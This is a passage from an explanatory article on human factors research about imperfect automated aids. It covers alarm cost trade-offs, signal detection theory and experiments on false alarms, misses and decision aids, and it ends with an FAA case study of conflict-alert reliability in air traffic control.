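People often dispute the costs, especially when a miss means a death and a false alarm means wasted time, but they may not need to agree on a figure. In the original example, the machine is the better choice if a miss is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. A group whose estimates range from 100 to 10,000 can therefore choose the machine, while a group whose estimates range from 10 to 100 still has to settle whether the ratio is above 26. Medical researchers use the same kind of ratio in a measure called net benefit. Calling the cost of a miss infinite does not help, because the policy with the lowest expected cost would then be to raise an alarm in every case.

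Unknown base rates cause a similar problem. With the cost of a false alarm set at 50 and the original thresholds, the person has the lower expected cost at a base rate of 1%, but the machine does above 1.3%. Few organisations know the frequency of a rare hazard that precisely, and it may change after they choose. If a false alarm costs only 1, the machine has the lower expected cost at any base rate above about 0.03%, so a rough guess is good enough. Designers can repeat the calculation over the plausible range of each input with little effort to see whether they need a precise estimate.

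A base rate assumes that each case either is a hazard or is not, but a worn bearing may be somewhere in between. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) value standard signal detection theory because it measures people, machines and the two together on one scale, but point out that it sorts the world into two categories with no overlap. Their alternative lets a case count as a signal to some degree.

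Correlated errors are the main reason a human backup may help less than hoped. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and of a doctor and an AI who each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. But if the doctor also wrongly flags one in five of the healthy people whom the AI wrongly flags, two flags mean only about a 20% chance. The pair in the running example, with its expected cost of 0.16, is just as vulnerable to correlated errors. If the person misses every hazard that the machine misses, and raises false alarms only when the machine does too, the pair does exactly as well as the machine alone and her salary is wasted.

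An average also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose each of a thousand control rooms has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a hazard on a given day. If a thousand people make these errors independently, there will be about one miss a day and almost never more than five or six. If all the rooms run the same software and a single fault causes the misses, there will be none on most days, but about once in three years all thousand rooms will fail together. The expected number of misses is the same, but a firm or public service that could absorb one a day might not survive a thousand at once. Expected cost treats the two arrangements as equal unless the analyst assigns a separate cost to the joint failure.

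Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss limiting cases of their method and criteria other than expected value. Decision theory offers some well-known ones. A regulator can cap one kind of error, for instance by requiring a miss rate of at most 10%, and then choose the qualifying candidate with the fewest false alarms. In the example, only the machine qualifies at the original thresholds. Someone who knows nothing about the base rate can use *minimax*, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad. Both candidates do worst if every case is a hazard. The person's misses would then cost 200 per case and the machine's 50, so minimax picks the machine even when false alarms are costly. The drawback is that minimax ignores the fact that hazards are rare.

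Changing the quantity to be minimised can be enough to change which level of automation is best. Inagaki describes a simulation he ran with Furukawa and Niwa of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under various assumptions about the reliability of the operators and the automation. Level 6, at which the computer acts unless the operator objects in time, gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 gave the lowest mental workload.

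## Experiments on people using imperfect aids

Any calculation of expected cost depends on an assumption about how people use an aid that is sometimes wrong. Human factors researchers have tested such assumptions for decades. In a typical experiment, volunteers monitor a simulated cockpit, control room or radar display with the help of an aid that makes a planned number of errors, and the researchers compare their performance with that of people who do the same job without the aid.

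### How reliable an aid has to be

An aid can leave people worse off if it distracts them or if they trust it too much. The *crossover point* is the reliability below which a person does worse with the aid than without it.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated this point from earlier experiments in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the FAA. Wickens and Dixon included experiments in which participants could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made errors, some participants worked without an aid, and the aid's reliability could be calculated. These experiments gave 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Each comparison scored 1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference.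 A few comparisons, from experiments that tested several reliability levels, scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line through the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

Accounts differ on how many studies the 35 comparisons came from. The abstract of the 2007 article gives 20, while Rein and colleagues count 16. But they kept nine of the original studies and name eight that they left out, which makes 17. Some papers contain several experiments, which might explain the difference.

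The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty, because many of the 35 comparisons come from the same experiments or the same laboratory and so are not independent. The scores also depend on the number of participants, since a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large experiment and a small experiment can miss a big difference. Rein and colleagues point out that only five of the 16 studies found any significant harm from an aid, and three of those five had no direct comparison with unaided performance. When they repeated the analysis with effect sizes instead of scores, the crossover point was 0.65, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.72.

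Effect size is usually measured with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Values around 0.2 are small and values around 0.8 are large. A negative value here means that people did worse with the aid. The effect sizes that Rein and colleagues collected suggest that the task matters at least as much as the aid's reliability. In one visual search experiment, an aid that was 67% reliable improved performance by about 3 standard deviations. In a drone simulation, an aid that was 80% reliable made no significant difference, and both estimates were slightly negative (−0.33 and −0.02).

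The two tasks differ in ways that could explain this. People searching a cluttered display have nothing else to do, and even a mediocre aid shows them where to look first. The drone operators had several jobs at once, and their aid monitored gauges with green and red zones, which the operators could read at a glance. An aid adds little if the person can easily do the job herself, and each alert still interrupts her other work.

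A crossover point stated as a share of correct outputs is also hard to apply outside the laboratory. Hazards are common in many of these experiments, but when a hazard is rare, a detector can be right far more than 70% of the time by never raising an alert. One experiment in the FAA note used an aid that was right 95% of the time but caught only 40% of the signals. The 0.70 figure is therefore best used as a warning. Scoring above it is very little evidence that an aid helps, but if an aid is right less than about 70% of the time on a balanced set of cases, its designer should have other evidence that it does.

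People also gain less than they could from aids well above the crossover point. *Leaving money on the table* reports experiments in which 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid. Their performance with the aid was throughout below what the best possible use of it would have achieved, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. They did not increase their dependence on the aid enough as it improved. A designer who assumes an ideal user will therefore overestimate the benefit of a better detector, especially for the best detectors.

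### False alarms and misses

Two equally reliable aids can make opposite errors, one mostly false alarms and the other mostly misses. Joachim Meyer separated two kinds of dependence on an aid. *Compliance* means responding when the aid raises an alert, and *reliance* means trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, because the operator learns that alerts are often wrong. Misses should reduce reliance, so she has to keep checking the raw data, which takes attention from her other tasks.

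If false alarms only slowed people's responses to alerts and misses only made them check constantly, a designer could choose between the errors by weighing one effect against the other. Dixon and Wickens tested whether the effects are separate in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Pilots flew a simulated drone between waypoints, searched for targets on the ground and watched four gauges, with an aid meant to sound an alert when a system failed. More misses affected only reliance, as expected. More false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance, but the measures were too weak to confirm this. At a reliability of 64%, the effect sizes in the FAA note were −0.78 and −0.42 for the aid prone to false alarms, and −0.43 and −0.68 for the aid prone to misses, so neither kind of error was clearly worse.

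*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) describes a more sensitive experiment. Thirty-two students, in four groups of eight, each used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on a target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to judge whether the gauge's value had left a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials that counted.

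One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but raised an alert in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. The other never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
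| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time to failures, in seconds | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time after a true alert, in seconds | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

(The text of the report gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, apparently by mistake, since it also states that the perfect aid may have reduced the error.)

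The group with the miss-prone aid behaved much as Meyer's distinction predicts. They responded to true alerts as fast as the group with the perfect aid, so their compliance had not fallen. They tracked the ball less well because they were checking the gauge for failures the aid might have missed.

The false alarms hurt performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. This is the cry-wolf effect, although the students rarely ignored alerts outright. They acted on 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones. More surprisingly, they tracked the ball badly even while the aid was silent. They seem to have kept looking at the gauge, even though this aid never missed a failure and they could have waited for an alert.

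Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Frequent alerts may disrupt attention for longer than the alerts last. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, and may persuade people that the aid is generally bad. Or people may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alert faster. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had seen the same shift when they tracked pilots' eyes in an earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). When false alarms were frequent, the pilots looked more at the raw data behind the alerts and less at their other tasks.

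The size of the effect is uncertain, because each group had only eight people. The two imperfect aids produced statistically significant differences in sensitivity and response time, but not in tracking error. The result is still troubling for designers, because compliance suffered even though 40 of the 72 alerts were true. That is a positive predictive value of 56%, far better than many real warning systems achieve.

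Other work is more favourable to false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a tracking task while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. In the first experiment the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in each block of 80 aircraft, and in the second it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the second aid, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false alarm rate can be justified because misses have serious consequences. In her dissertation, however, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms led to larger tracking errors and poorer working memory.

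Two differences between the experiments may matter. The aid in the second traffic experiment raised an alert for 47% of harmless aircraft, while the aid in the gauge experiment raised one on 80% of harmless trials. Traffic conflicts also develop slowly, so a pilot who waits a few seconds before responding sees more of the other aircraft's path and can judge the conflict better. A student gains nothing by waiting to respond to a failed gauge.

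In the expected cost formula, C_F, the cost of a false alarm, should therefore include the time spent on that alert, slower responses to later true alerts, and any harm to the operator's other tasks. The last two probably rise with the number of false alarms, so the designer can't treat C_F as fixed while lowering the threshold.

### Graded alerts

One possible remedy is a graded alert, or likelihood alert, which indicates the estimated likelihood of a problem. For example, it might show amber for a possible conflict and red for a probable one. In principle, this extra information can only improve users' decisions.

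Experiments on graded alerts have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe describe two earlier experiments with encouraging results. Sorkin and two colleagues found in 1988 that graded alerts improved performance on the alerted task when a second task was difficult. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that graded visual cues made people more accurate in a search task, though without a second task. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one. In their first experiment, the graded alert sped up responses when the tracking task was easy and slowed them down when it was hard, the opposite of what a busy pilot needs. Colcombe's dissertation also reported that graded alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

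The design of the aid may explain the lack of benefit in the traffic experiments. In the first experiment, 78% of the two-level aid's alerts were true, compared with 81% of the three-level aid's top-level alerts and 48% of its middle-level ones. The top level was therefore barely more reliable than a plain alert. When the aid was silent, a conflict followed equally often with both aids, more than a quarter of the time. A pilot who understood these figures perfectly would have had little reason to behave differently with the third level.

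Graded alerts should help more when the aid can separate near-certain cases from doubtful ones, but people may still fail to use the information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave participants a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. Their performance with it approached that of the least efficient teamwork model in the study, and they worked less efficiently with the aid than pairs of people did with each other. A designer therefore has reason to test a graded alert on its intended users, at a realistic workload, before relying on it to make a low threshold tolerable.

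### When the aid recommends a decision

The 2000 framework allows information to be automated more than decisions when the automation is imperfect. Parasuraman and colleagues based this partly on *Status or recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), an experiment in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some people received each aircraft's status, and others received a recommendation. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered more among those who received recommendations.

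*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two later experiments that found a similar pattern with other tasks. In one, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice in flight. One version told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, which call for different responses, and a second also recommended a response. Pilots made better decisions with either version when it was right, but worse decisions than with no aid when it was wrong, often because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong aids harmed decisions more when they also recommended a response.

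Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared one form of information automation with three levels of decision automation in a simulated military command task. All four aids helped when they were accurate. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than unaided ones, and the drop was greatest when the aid named a single best option. An aid that gives only one option leaves people with no others to compare it with, and they might have noticed the error while comparing.

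In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, where valves could leak or stick and sensors could fail. Some worked without an aid, and the others had one of three. All three aids diagnosed faults. The second also recommended repairs, and the third carried them out if the student approved. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, and the size of the benefit depended on how much they did. Students who had used the most automated one had trouble doing the task by hand after the aid broke down. But students followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with all three aids.

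This last result may contradict the earlier experiments less than it seems to. A diagnosis such as "the valve is stuck open" nearly determines which repair to order, so even the simplest of these aids came close to recommending a decision. Although this aid was nominally information automation with the raw data available, checking its diagnosis took effort, because a student had to open several separate readings, each of which disappeared after ten seconds.

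The effort of checking matters because many people skip it. In earlier experiments on the same simulated system, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked every reading they needed. A minority had checked and followed the wrong diagnosis anyway. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people discount evidence against the aid, while others look at it without taking it in. Making the raw data easy to see addresses only the failure to look at it.

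An aid that only directs attention could cause the same kind of error. A bright arrow pointing at one object technically leaves a person free to look elsewhere, but it is meant to stop her from doing so. The strength of an aid's influence may therefore matter as well as its stage.

Newer experiments with AI advice test whether a different display could preserve the person's own judgment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared two designs in a web experiment with 290 participants. A recommendation-driven system proposes an answer, while a hypothesis-driven one helps the person weigh the evidence for possible answers. They analysed the decisions with signal detection theory and report that two designs can lead to similar performance but different biases. A designer who compares only the share of correct decisions could miss this difference.

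The kind of error also affects whether people use advice, so a person may treat two aids with the same error rate differently. Short (2026), in *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use*, asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether to close a school because of expected snow. In the first experiment, the forecasting aid made errors because the weather is hard to predict. In the second, it made errors because its algorithm was faulty.

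### The lumberjack effect and its critics

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. A degree is higher if the automation covers later stages or works at a higher level within a stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings matched using a correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

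| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance but make breakdowns worse. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The meta-analysis found no middle degree of automation that avoids the trade-off.

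The trade-off looked sharpest where automation crossed from analysing information to selecting actions. For the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. However, the results for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, both by the same Berlin group (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch). A rank correlation also measures how consistently one condition beats another, not by how much. The boundary is plausible and agrees with the experiments on wrong advice, but a correlation from two experiments can't establish it.

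Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the trade-off may not exist in complex work. They studied professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant and did not find the pattern the meta-analysis predicts. In their view, laboratory tasks leave out much of what affects a real operator's performance, such as years of training, written procedures and colleagues in the same room.

Wickens and three colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test. They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen an unsuitable kind of automation, had no measure of routine performance, and assessed situation awareness inappropriately. The study may also have had too few participants to detect the effect. They added that the operators' own ratings did support it.

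This evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A small experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none, and the reply gives good reasons for caution about this one. But the meta-analysis is also weak on the disputed point, because only three of its 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations. The researchers saw no difference between those three and the rest, but with so few they could easily have missed one. For a control room, it is better to treat the trade-off as a risk to test for than as an established fact.

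### From students to trained operators

Most of the evidence in this field comes from students who practise an unfamiliar task for minutes or hours. These experiments can show how attention works under load, because a student watching two displays has the same basic limits as a pilot. If frequent alerts slow the student down even when she knows exactly what errors to expect, designers should take the risk seriously. Experiments can also isolate causes, which is nearly impossible in a working control room, where a new aid often comes with new procedures and new staff.

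Experiments on students are much less useful for predicting the size of an effect. An expert may read a gauge in a fraction of the time a student needs, which makes an alert less valuable but also quicker to check. The few results from professionals show that findings from students don't always carry over. In Rovira and Parasuraman's (2010) experiment with certified air traffic controllers, an aid that was right 75% of the time, and erred only through false alarms, improved performance by about half a standard deviation. An aid that was right 67% of the time, and erred only through misses, made practically no difference. Because the two aids also differed in reliability, the result doesn't prove that controllers tolerate false alarms better than misses, but it gives no sign that false alarms are especially harmful to their performance.

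Short sessions probably also understate how much people come to trust a very reliable system. Researchers need many errors to get usable data in an hour, so participants see the aid fail often. Manzey and colleagues found that failures changed people's behaviour more than good experiences did. They also report from earlier work that people who had never seen an aid fail checked it less. An operator whose system last failed three years ago is more like those people than like a student who sees an error every few minutes. Her skill and sense of responsibility may make up for this, but a one-hour experiment can't show whether they do.

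### Noticing that an aid has become worse

All these experiments used aids with a fixed reliability or a sudden breakdown. Over long use, an aid can also gradually get worse without warning, for example because a sensor wears or the cases change. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how large such a drop must be before people notice it.

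Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. They first learned the aid's reliability, either 75% or 90%, in training that usually lasted 60 trials. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked the individual outputs and pressed a button when they first judged that the aid had become worse. Each person went through 12 such scenarios.

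The table shows the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button, calculated from the statistical model that Tan and colleagues fitted.

| Initial reliability | Actual drop | After 20 trials | After 60 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 1% | 4% | 9% |
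| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% |

Participants nearly always noticed a 10-point drop in reliability eventually, but took dozens of trials to do so. They missed a 5-point drop from 90% almost half the time. After 100 trials, they had a 50% chance of reporting a drop of 2.5 points if the aid started at 75%, and of 4.6 points if it started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability makes people dismiss early errors as chance.

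Participants were more willing to report a decline with the 75% aid, whether or not there was one, so the results don't show that people are better at monitoring bad aids. They reported a decline in nearly a third of the scenarios where nothing had changed, against about one in eleven with the 90% aid. In terms of signal detection theory, the difference between the aids lies largely in the participants' threshold for reporting a decline. By the fitted figures, they distinguished a 5-point drop from no drop better when the aid started at 90%. That makes sense, because a fall from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth.

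Chance also limits how well anyone could tell two error rates apart in 100 trials. An aid with a reliability of 90% makes 10 errors on average, but if errors occur at random, the count will often range from 7 to 13. An aid with a reliability of 85% makes 15 on average, with a slightly wider spread. Even someone who kept a perfect tally and knew the original error rate would confuse the two about one time in five. Part of the delay in the experiment may therefore come from the small number of errors, and better training could not remove that part.

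Real operators have a harder task in most respects than the participants, who knew that a decline was possible, had been asked to look for one, and could verify each output. An operator who follows an aid without checking it may never learn that an output was wrong. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise the aid's recent performance, so that people don't have to keep track of errors in their heads. Such a display needs the true answer for at least a sample of cases. A factory can get this by inspecting some screens a second time, but the true answer is much harder to get when it emerges months later or when the operator's response prevents the predicted event.

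## Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. At cruising altitude over the United States, two aircraft have lost separation when they are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict is a loss of separation that will happen unless someone acts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used air traffic control as the worked example for their framework in 2000.

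They recommended high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information if designers can show that the system is reliable. They accepted high levels for choosing and carrying out decisions only where the risk is low. In all other situations, automation of these tasks should not exceed level 4, at which the computer may suggest a course of action but the controller decides and instructs the pilot.

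These levels are upper limits, so a designer can choose a lower one if a permitted level overloads controllers or erodes their skills. The limit on information automation also depends on the word "reliable", which the framework does not quantify. Software that predicts conflicts is information automation because it projects flight paths and flags pairs of aircraft that will come too close, without proposing what to do. Whether controllers should see its predictions therefore depends largely on what counts as reliable enough, which the FAA tried to determine in 2012.

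### Two ways of predicting a conflict

Two controllers can share responsibility for a block of airspace. The radar controller watches the radar display and talks to the pilots, while an associate uses a second display to plan further ahead. In the American system that Rein and colleagues studied, each display had its own conflict detector.

*Conflict Alert* uses the present speed and heading of each aircraft to predict losses of separation two to three minutes ahead. When it predicts one, the labels of both aircraft flash on the radar display. *Conflict Probe* also uses flight plans and route changes that controllers have cleared, and it predicts the most likely conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its warnings appeared only on the associate's display, as coloured numbers beside the aircraft. Red meant that the predicted paths came too close, and yellow meant that only the margins of uncertainty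 around them did.

Predicting conflicts 20 minutes ahead instead of two gives a controller time to solve a problem with a small change of course, but it also makes errors more likely. An airliner at 480 knots covers 160 nautical miles in 20 minutes. If an error in the wind forecast makes its predicted speed wrong by 2%, its predicted position will be off by more than 3 miles, which is over half the required separation. Over two minutes, the same speed error puts the position off by about a third of a mile.

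A radar controller working alone in heavy traffic hardly looks at the associate's display, so she misses the conflict probe's warnings when they would help most. The FAA considered showing them on the radar display as well. Controllers generally believed that the probe gave far too many false alerts, and the FAA worried that these would distract the radar controller, who talks to the aircraft. Its engineers were already testing changes to the software. Rein and colleagues had to determine how accurate the probe needed to be and then test whether the changed version was accurate enough.

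### The search for a pass mark

For the pass mark they turned to the laboratory, with a meta-analysis of 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Each comparison gave the reliability of an aid and its effect size, Cohen's *d*. The best-fitting straight line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The fitted line crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to Wickens and Dixon's 0.70. To see how far chance could have moved this point, Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from the 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each. The 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect size.

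The crossover point is even less certain than the interval suggests. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two studies by the same research group, with very similar tasks. Without those studies there would be no crossover point, because every remaining effect was zero or positive. None of the aids had a reliability below 60%, so the lower end of the interval is below any reliability that was tested.

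Rein and colleagues also doubted that the figure would apply to controllers. By their count, only one of the 12 studies dealt with air traffic control, and most participants were not experts in the task. An experienced controller already detects conflicts well, so an aid that is right 80% or even 90% of the time might make her worse at it.

A search for a threshold on three other measures found no reliable relation between any of them and the benefit of an aid. Hit rate and positive predictive value hardly correlated with effect size. A higher false alarm rate seemed to go with a smaller benefit, but the trend reversed without the four most influential comparisons.

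This is weak evidence that the three measures don't matter. Many of the studies did not report enough data to calculate a false alarm rate, and a hit rate means little without one. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, the aid prone to false alarms had a perfect hit rate but still produced the two worst effects in the collection.

### How the probe both passed and failed

Ordinary traffic recordings contain very few conflicts because controllers resolve most of them first, so the FAA's engineers could not use them to test the probe. Instead, they took recordings from the Washington and Chicago control centres, shifted flights in time so that aircraft that had never met came close to each other, and ran the altered traffic through a simulation.

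For Washington, they counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically, which gave about 17,000 encounters. For Chicago, the limits were 30 miles and 5,000 feet, which gave about 11,000. The probe missed almost no conflicts outright, so in the Washington analysis they also counted alerts that came too late as misses.

Rein and colleagues calculated reliability from these counts in two ways. The best case is the usual share of correct outputs, where silence about a pair that stays safely apart counts as a success, or *correct rejection*:

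(hits + correct rejections) / (hits + correct rejections + misses + false alarms)

The worst case gives no credit for silence:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The table compares the probe before and after the changes.

| | Washington, before | Washington, after | Chicago, before | Chicago, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, best case | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.876 | 0.948 |
| Reliability, worst case | 0.104 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 0.244 |
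| Hit rate | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.989 |
| False alarm rate | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.126 | 0.053 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.105 | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.245 |

The "after" figures somewhat overstate the improvement. The engineers tried 30 variants on the Washington traffic, and each figure comes from the variant that did best on that measure, so perhaps no single variant achieved them all. The Chicago change removed encounters in which an aircraft had strayed well off its route, so some of the gain there may come from a change in what the engineers counted rather than from better predictions.

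For the same alerts about the same aircraft, the changed probe scored about 0.95 in the best case and about 0.2 in the worst. The best-case score is far above the pass mark and above the whole interval around it, while the worst-case score is below the whole interval.

### Why easy cases inflate reliability

An example with invented numbers shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the probe catches 9 of 10 real conflicts and also raises 36 false alarms, all about pairs of aircraft that pass within 10 miles of each other. An analyst has to choose which harmless pairs to include.

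| Harmless pairs included | Correct rejections | Reliability | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 36 that caused an alert | 0 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| All 100 that pass within 10 miles | 64 | 66% | 36% | 20% |
| All 1,000 that pass within 25 miles | 964 | 96% | 3.6% | 20% |

The controller sees the same 45 alerts in all three rows. The analyst raises the probe's calculated reliability from 20% to 96% by drawing a wider circle, which adds pairs of aircraft so far apart that no reasonable detector would flag them. These pairs count as correct rejections, so they also lower the false alarm rate. Only the hit rate and the positive predictive value stay the same, because neither formula includes correct rejections.

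The FAA's own figures show that the best case is easy to meet. The rates in the table imply that real conflicts made up about 1% of the Washington encounters and a little under 2% of the Chicago ones. A probe that never raised an alert would therefore have scored about 0.99 at Washington and 0.98 at Chicago, passing by a wider margin than the real probe did.

The worst case is also an unfair test because it treats all silence as worthless, although a controller does learn something when the probe gives no alert for two aircraft that will pass 7 miles apart. The pass mark of 0.65 also mixes the two ways of counting. Some of the 12 studies reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as many as 95% of the events, so nobody can say which of the probe's two scores to compare with the pass mark.

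Rein and colleagues sensibly proposed that an output should raise the score only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information. Few controllers would think about two aircraft 24 miles and 3,000 feet apart, so the score should not rise when the system gives no alert about them. Rein and colleagues suggested showing controllers a range of encounters and asking which they would want to know about.

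The same principle applies to false alarms. A pair that would pass 5.5 miles apart is officially harmless, but many controllers would watch it, and some would move one of the aircraft. Fuzzy signal detection theory allows a case to be partly a hazard, so it treats the probe's alerts for such pairs as partly correct. On the Washington traffic, this raised the best positive predictive value from 0.198 to 0.348 and the worst-case reliability from 0.192 to 0.330. The best-case reliability rose only from 0.964 to 0.970 because it already included so many easy cases.

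Rein and colleagues thought positive predictive value was the most promising measure they examined for controllers, because it is easy to explain. At Washington, the changes reduced the number of false alerts for each true one from about nine to about four. But the researchers had no threshold for an acceptable value, and did not say whether the probe was good enough for the radar display. Positive predictive value also doesn't measure how often alerts come. If one alert in five is true, there could be four false alerts an hour, which are a minor irritation, or forty, which would make the display hard to use. A decision about the radar display probably requires both the positive predictive value and the alert rate.

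### False alerts in working control centres

Evidence from real control rooms exists only for the short-range Conflict Alert, which has always been on the radar display. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of Conflict Alerts were nuisances in en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. It also estimated that 91% of en route warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. The estimates were based on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded.

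Laboratory evidence suggests that such rates should produce a cry-wolf effect, and some accounts of collisions have partly blamed one. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested for this effect in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They examined radar tracks around 497 Conflict Alerts from five facilities and determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

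The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

The 47% and 62% figures do not necessarily contradict each other. If a controller has already seen a conflict and is about to deal with it, an alert about it is correct based on the aircraft's tracks but still a nuisance to her.

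In the gauge experiment, by contrast, the aid prone to false alarms made students much slower to respond, although its share of true alerts was almost the same as the 53% at the five facilities. The nature of the work probably explains much of the difference. The students had to look away from their tracking task to check a gauge that was hard to read. A controller is already watching the aircraft and can check an alert by glancing at two of them. The conflict also develops over minutes, so the controller has usually noticed it before the alert.

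If a controller has already noticed a conflict before the alert, her response shows little about how much she trusts the alert, because she would turn the aircraft just as early even if she thought Conflict Alert useless. The study is therefore good evidence that false alerts did not make controllers neglect conflicts, but much weaker evidence that they still took the alerts seriously. This matters in the rare case in which a controller has overlooked a conflict and only the alert can draw her attention to it.

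Facilities with many false alerts may also have busier airspace or more experienced staff, which could hide an effect of the false alerts in this study. Only about 260 of the alerts were true, or roughly 50 per facility, so a modest increase in missed responses would have been hard to detect. Radar tracks also cannot show whether an alert interrupted a controller's other work, which is where several experiments found the harm.

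A faulty aid can impair even experienced professionals' performance. In a simulation with experienced controllers, a conflict detection aid improved performance and reduced workload when it worked properly, but when it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict less well with it than manually. These controllers could rely on the aid, while those in the five facilities seem to have mostly detected conflicts themselves.

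A false alert rate of 47% was harmless in the five American facilities, but higher rates can be harmful. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examines 315 short-term conflict alerts that a system in West African upper airspace produced over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, which is 99.4%, although the abstract gives 99.9%. A controller there would have seen about one alert a day and two real ones in nearly a year. About half the alerts in the American facilities were real, so controllers had good reason to keep checking them, while experience gave controllers in West Africa very little reason to do so. The paper warns that controllers may come to disregard such alerts, especially when they sound the same as other alarms. It also mentions that controllers there use other, accurate tools to anticipate conflicts, which may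 be why the centre could tolerate so many false alerts.

### The probe on the radar display

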